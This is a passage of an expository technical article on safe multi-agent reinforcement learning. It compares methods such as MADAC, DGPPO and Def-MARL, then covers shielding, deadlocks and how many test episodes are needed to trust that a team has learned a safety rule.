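In the example, h is the number of cells left before the stairs. With γ_h = 0.9, the discounted values of h along the robot's path are 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, 0.81 × 0 = 0, and 0.729 × (−1) = −0.729. Their minimum is negative, so the state is unsafe. If the robot starts three cells away, the minimum is zero and it stops in time. The states with a value of at least zero form a controlled invariant set, which the team can stay in forever by following that policy.

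Each agent learns two policies. The safety policy is trained only to raise the safety value. Within the safe set, the task policy is trained to earn reward using only actions that keep the team in the set. Outside the set, the task policy copies the safety policy. The agents update one at a time, so with n agents and C actions each, an update compares about C·n options per state instead of Cⁿ.

In a finite environment, this process provably ends in a generalised Nash equilibrium, where no agent can raise the team's reward by changing only its own policy without taking the team out of the safe set. But the safe set may be smaller than necessary. Suppose two robots are pushing a cart towards the stairs. The cart stops if both brake, but if only one brakes, it swings into a wall before it would have reached the stairs. If neither robot brakes under the initial safety policy, neither can improve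 the safety value alone. The method then classifies the state as unsafe, although the robots could have stopped the cart by braking together.

Li and Azizan tested a neural-network version, MADAC, on three simulated walking robots, each controlled jointly by two to four agents. It earned much more reward than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, the expected-cost algorithms for teams, with about as many violations or fewer. Some of that advantage probably comes from the underlying learning algorithm, because on one robot MADAC also earned far more than HAPPO, which has no constraints. MADAC doesn't inherit the strict guarantee. Early in training on the simplest robot, the agents broke the speed limit heavily before they learned to slow down.

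### Learning how fast to approach danger

The method in the paper on discrete GCBFs, DGPPO, goes further and limits how quickly agents may use up their safety margin. It relies on a control barrier function B, which is at most zero in safe states and rises towards danger. If the team moves from x to x′, the condition is

B(x′) − B(x) + a·B(x) ≤ 0, or B(x′) ≤ (1 − a)·B(x).

With a = 0.3, a robot with a margin of 1 metre (B = −1) must still have at least 0.7 metres after the next step. It can approach an obstacle but has to slow down as it gets closer. With a = 0, the margin may never shrink, which makes the robot too cautious. With a = 1.2, the robot could go 0.2 metres past the limit. In tests, task performance was poor at 0 and behaviour was unsafe at 1.2, while the choice of value between 0 and 1 made little difference.

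Designing a barrier function by hand is difficult, so DGPPO learns one. The worst future violation under the agents' current policy, followed without random exploration, is a valid barrier function. Each agent estimates it from what it can sense nearby. Training improves task performance in states where the barrier condition holds and only reduces the violation in states where it doesn't.

Zhang and colleagues compared DGPPO with fixed penalties, a staged penalty and Lagrange multipliers on seven tasks with three agents. DGPPO's safety rate, the share of agents that stay safe for the entire episode, was close to 100% on every task, and its task performance was the best among the methods that were about as safe. No single fixed penalty or starting multiplier did well on every task. Task performance fell when the staged penalty increased, halfway and three-quarters of the way through training.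 On a task where agents form a line, teams trained with the staged penalty were mostly safe with five agents but not with seven, while DGPPO still worked well.

DGPPO itself uses a schedule for the weight on reducing violations, which starts at 1 and doubles at the same two points in training. A constant weight of 1 made the agents less safe, and constant weights of 4 or 8 slowed their progress on the task. Even a method designed for constraints at every step therefore benefited from a lower weight early in training.

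DGPPO took about 12 hours to train, compared with 10 for penalties and 14 for multipliers. But it needs twice as many environment steps per update because it has to run the policy both with and without random exploration, which would matter more on real robots.

### A budget for the task

Def-MARL, the method in the epigraph paper, gives the task a budget z. The original problem is to minimise the task cost J while keeping the worst violation h at or below zero. The equivalent "epigraph form" looks for the smallest z for which some policy achieves

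max{h, J − z} ≤ 0.

During training, the agents learn policies for many different values of z, a budget for the task cost J. Each step's cost reduces the remaining budget. If the constraint violation h is larger than J − z, training reduces the violation, and if J − z is larger, it reduces the task cost. Because z is subtracted from J, it can't make the updates grow without limit as a rising multiplier does.

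After training, each agent looks for the smallest budget at which it predicts no violation for itself. If robot 1 needs 27 units and robot 2 needs 24, both should use 27. In practice, the agents did about as well without sharing their budgets. On six navigation tasks with three agents, safety rates were between 97.9% and 99.0% without sharing. Adding a safety margin to the prediction also improved safety. On one task, the largest margin raised the safety rate from 93.4% to 100%, but it also raised the average task cost by about a quarter.

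Zhang and colleagues also trained a policy with eight agents and ran it with larger teams at the same density. The safety rate hardly fell, but it is measured per agent rather than per episode. The last column shows the share of episodes in which every agent would be safe if failures were independent.

| Agents | Safety rate | Unsafe agents per episode | Episodes with no unsafe agent |
|---|---|---|---|
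| 32 | 99.8% | 0.06 | 94% |
| 128 | 99.6% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 512 | 99.5% | 2.6 | 8% |

If agents always failed in colliding pairs, the last figure would be about 28%. Either way, most episodes can contain a violation even when the safety rate is near 100%.

The most revealing test for the full-specification reward was a narrow corridor with three goals on the far side. The team left one agent behind when the collision penalty was small and ignored the goals when it was large. A team trained with Def-MARL covered all three goals. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the penalties had changed which behaviour was optimal, but this doesn't seem right, because a team that never collides incurs no penalty at any weight. A safe team that covers all the goals therefore scores better than a safe team that ignores them. Def-MARL's safety rate on this task was about 98%, so its penalty would have been small.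 The penalised teams more likely failed to learn the best behaviour, as probably happened to the r5 teams in the smart factory.

Def-MARL also worked on real drones. Three drones passed through a corridor and covered all their goals in 16 out of 16 trials, and seven drones did so in nine out of nine. The comparison methods plan a few steps ahead with a known model. With goals assigned to each drone in advance, they succeeded in 87.5% of trials when planning was centralized and 62.5% when it wasn't. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a shield or a penalty on the drones. With only 16 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 17% at the 95% confidence level. Like DGPPO, Def-MARL guarantees safety only if training finds the exact solution, which doesn't happen with neural networks.

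### Deadlock at a shared exit

A shield guarantees safety but not progress. Both papers by Zhang and colleagues also object that blocking actions can leave robots in a standoff, like the two in the middle of the corridor. They cite other work for this claim, and neither they nor Ritz and colleagues test it with a shield.

Even if a step penalty gives the robots a reason to resolve the standoff during training, they still have to discover how. Suppose one robot must reverse three times in a row to let the other through. If it chooses among five actions at random, the probability of this is 1 in 125. Late in training, when only 5% of its actions are random, it reverses at random 1% of the time, so three reversals in a row happen about once in a million attempts. A shield added late in training is therefore more likely to leave robots stuck than one present from the start.

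A designer can also forbid a robot from entering the corridor while another is in it. This prevents the standoff, but the designer has to foresee it. The grid results of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that shielded agents can learn a good deal of coordination themselves. The agents reached their targets on all four maps, although on the MIT map they took 28 steps when 18 were enough. The drones trained with Def-MARL learned to pass through the corridor one by one without anyone assigning an order.

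### Agents that depend on the shield

If a robot chooses to drive on during an alarm and the shield makes it stop, the result is the same as if it had chosen to stop. The robot so far has no reason to prefer stopping, and may drive on once somebody removes the shield. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* accordingly limits its guarantee to the time the shield is in use.

The simplest response is to keep the shield on permanently. The robots' dependence on it then matters only if the shield fails, for instance by losing contact with one of them. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues also penalize each correction so that the agents learn the rule too, but this penalty can bring back the problem the shield was supposed to solve.

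A shield can make the untrained robot in the crowded corridor wait whenever it would otherwise bump into something. If the robot isn't punished when the shield steps in, moving no longer loses more reward than standing still, so the robot can keep exploring. If the punishment is as large as the original bump penalty, standing still is again the better choice until the robot has learned to deliver.

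### A shield for the hard rule and rewards for the rest

A designer can avoid this by staging the penalty for corrections. The shield enforces the hard rule from the first step, the robots learn their task and the soft rules from the reward, and the penalty starts once they can deliver. This removes the most serious objection to staging, because the robots can't break the hard rule even before the penalty starts. The designer can also choose weights for the soft rules without worrying that they are too low to enforce the hard one.

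A shield's effect on learning time is less certain. In the grid tests, agents with a central shield had the highest total reward for most of training, and every version converged. Part of that lead came from avoiding collision penalties. In the harder task with four agents, the shielded team earned less reward. A shield should speed up learning when it removes frequent penalties or early failures, and slow it down when it blocks useful actions. None of these studies combined a shield with a staged punishment, so the benefit of combining them is still a prediction.

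### Testing whether a rule is learned or enforced

The deciding test would train the same team in four ways: with the full-specification reward alone, with a shield and no punishment, with a shield and immediate punishment, and with a shield and delayed punishment. The building should include an alarm, which conflicts with the task, and a narrow exit, which requires coordination. Each group should train for the same number of steps. The experiment should record finished deliveries, standoffs, shield corrections, and episodes with at least one violation, during and after training.

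The researchers would then test every team with the shield switched off to see whether it has learned the rule or depends on the shield to enforce it. Depending on the shield is acceptable if the shield is reliable. They should also make the robots' brakes weaker than the shield's model assumes, because an error like this in the model could let the robots break the rule even when the shield works as designed.

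The number of test episodes limits how confident a team can be in a learned rule. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one episode in 1,000 has a violation, a team must complete about 3,000 episodes without one. The simulated tests of DGPPO and Def-MARL used 32 starting positions for each of three training runs, or 96 episodes per task. If the owner tolerates only one violation in a million episodes, the team would need about three million episodes without a violation, and checking a shield's model may be more practical.
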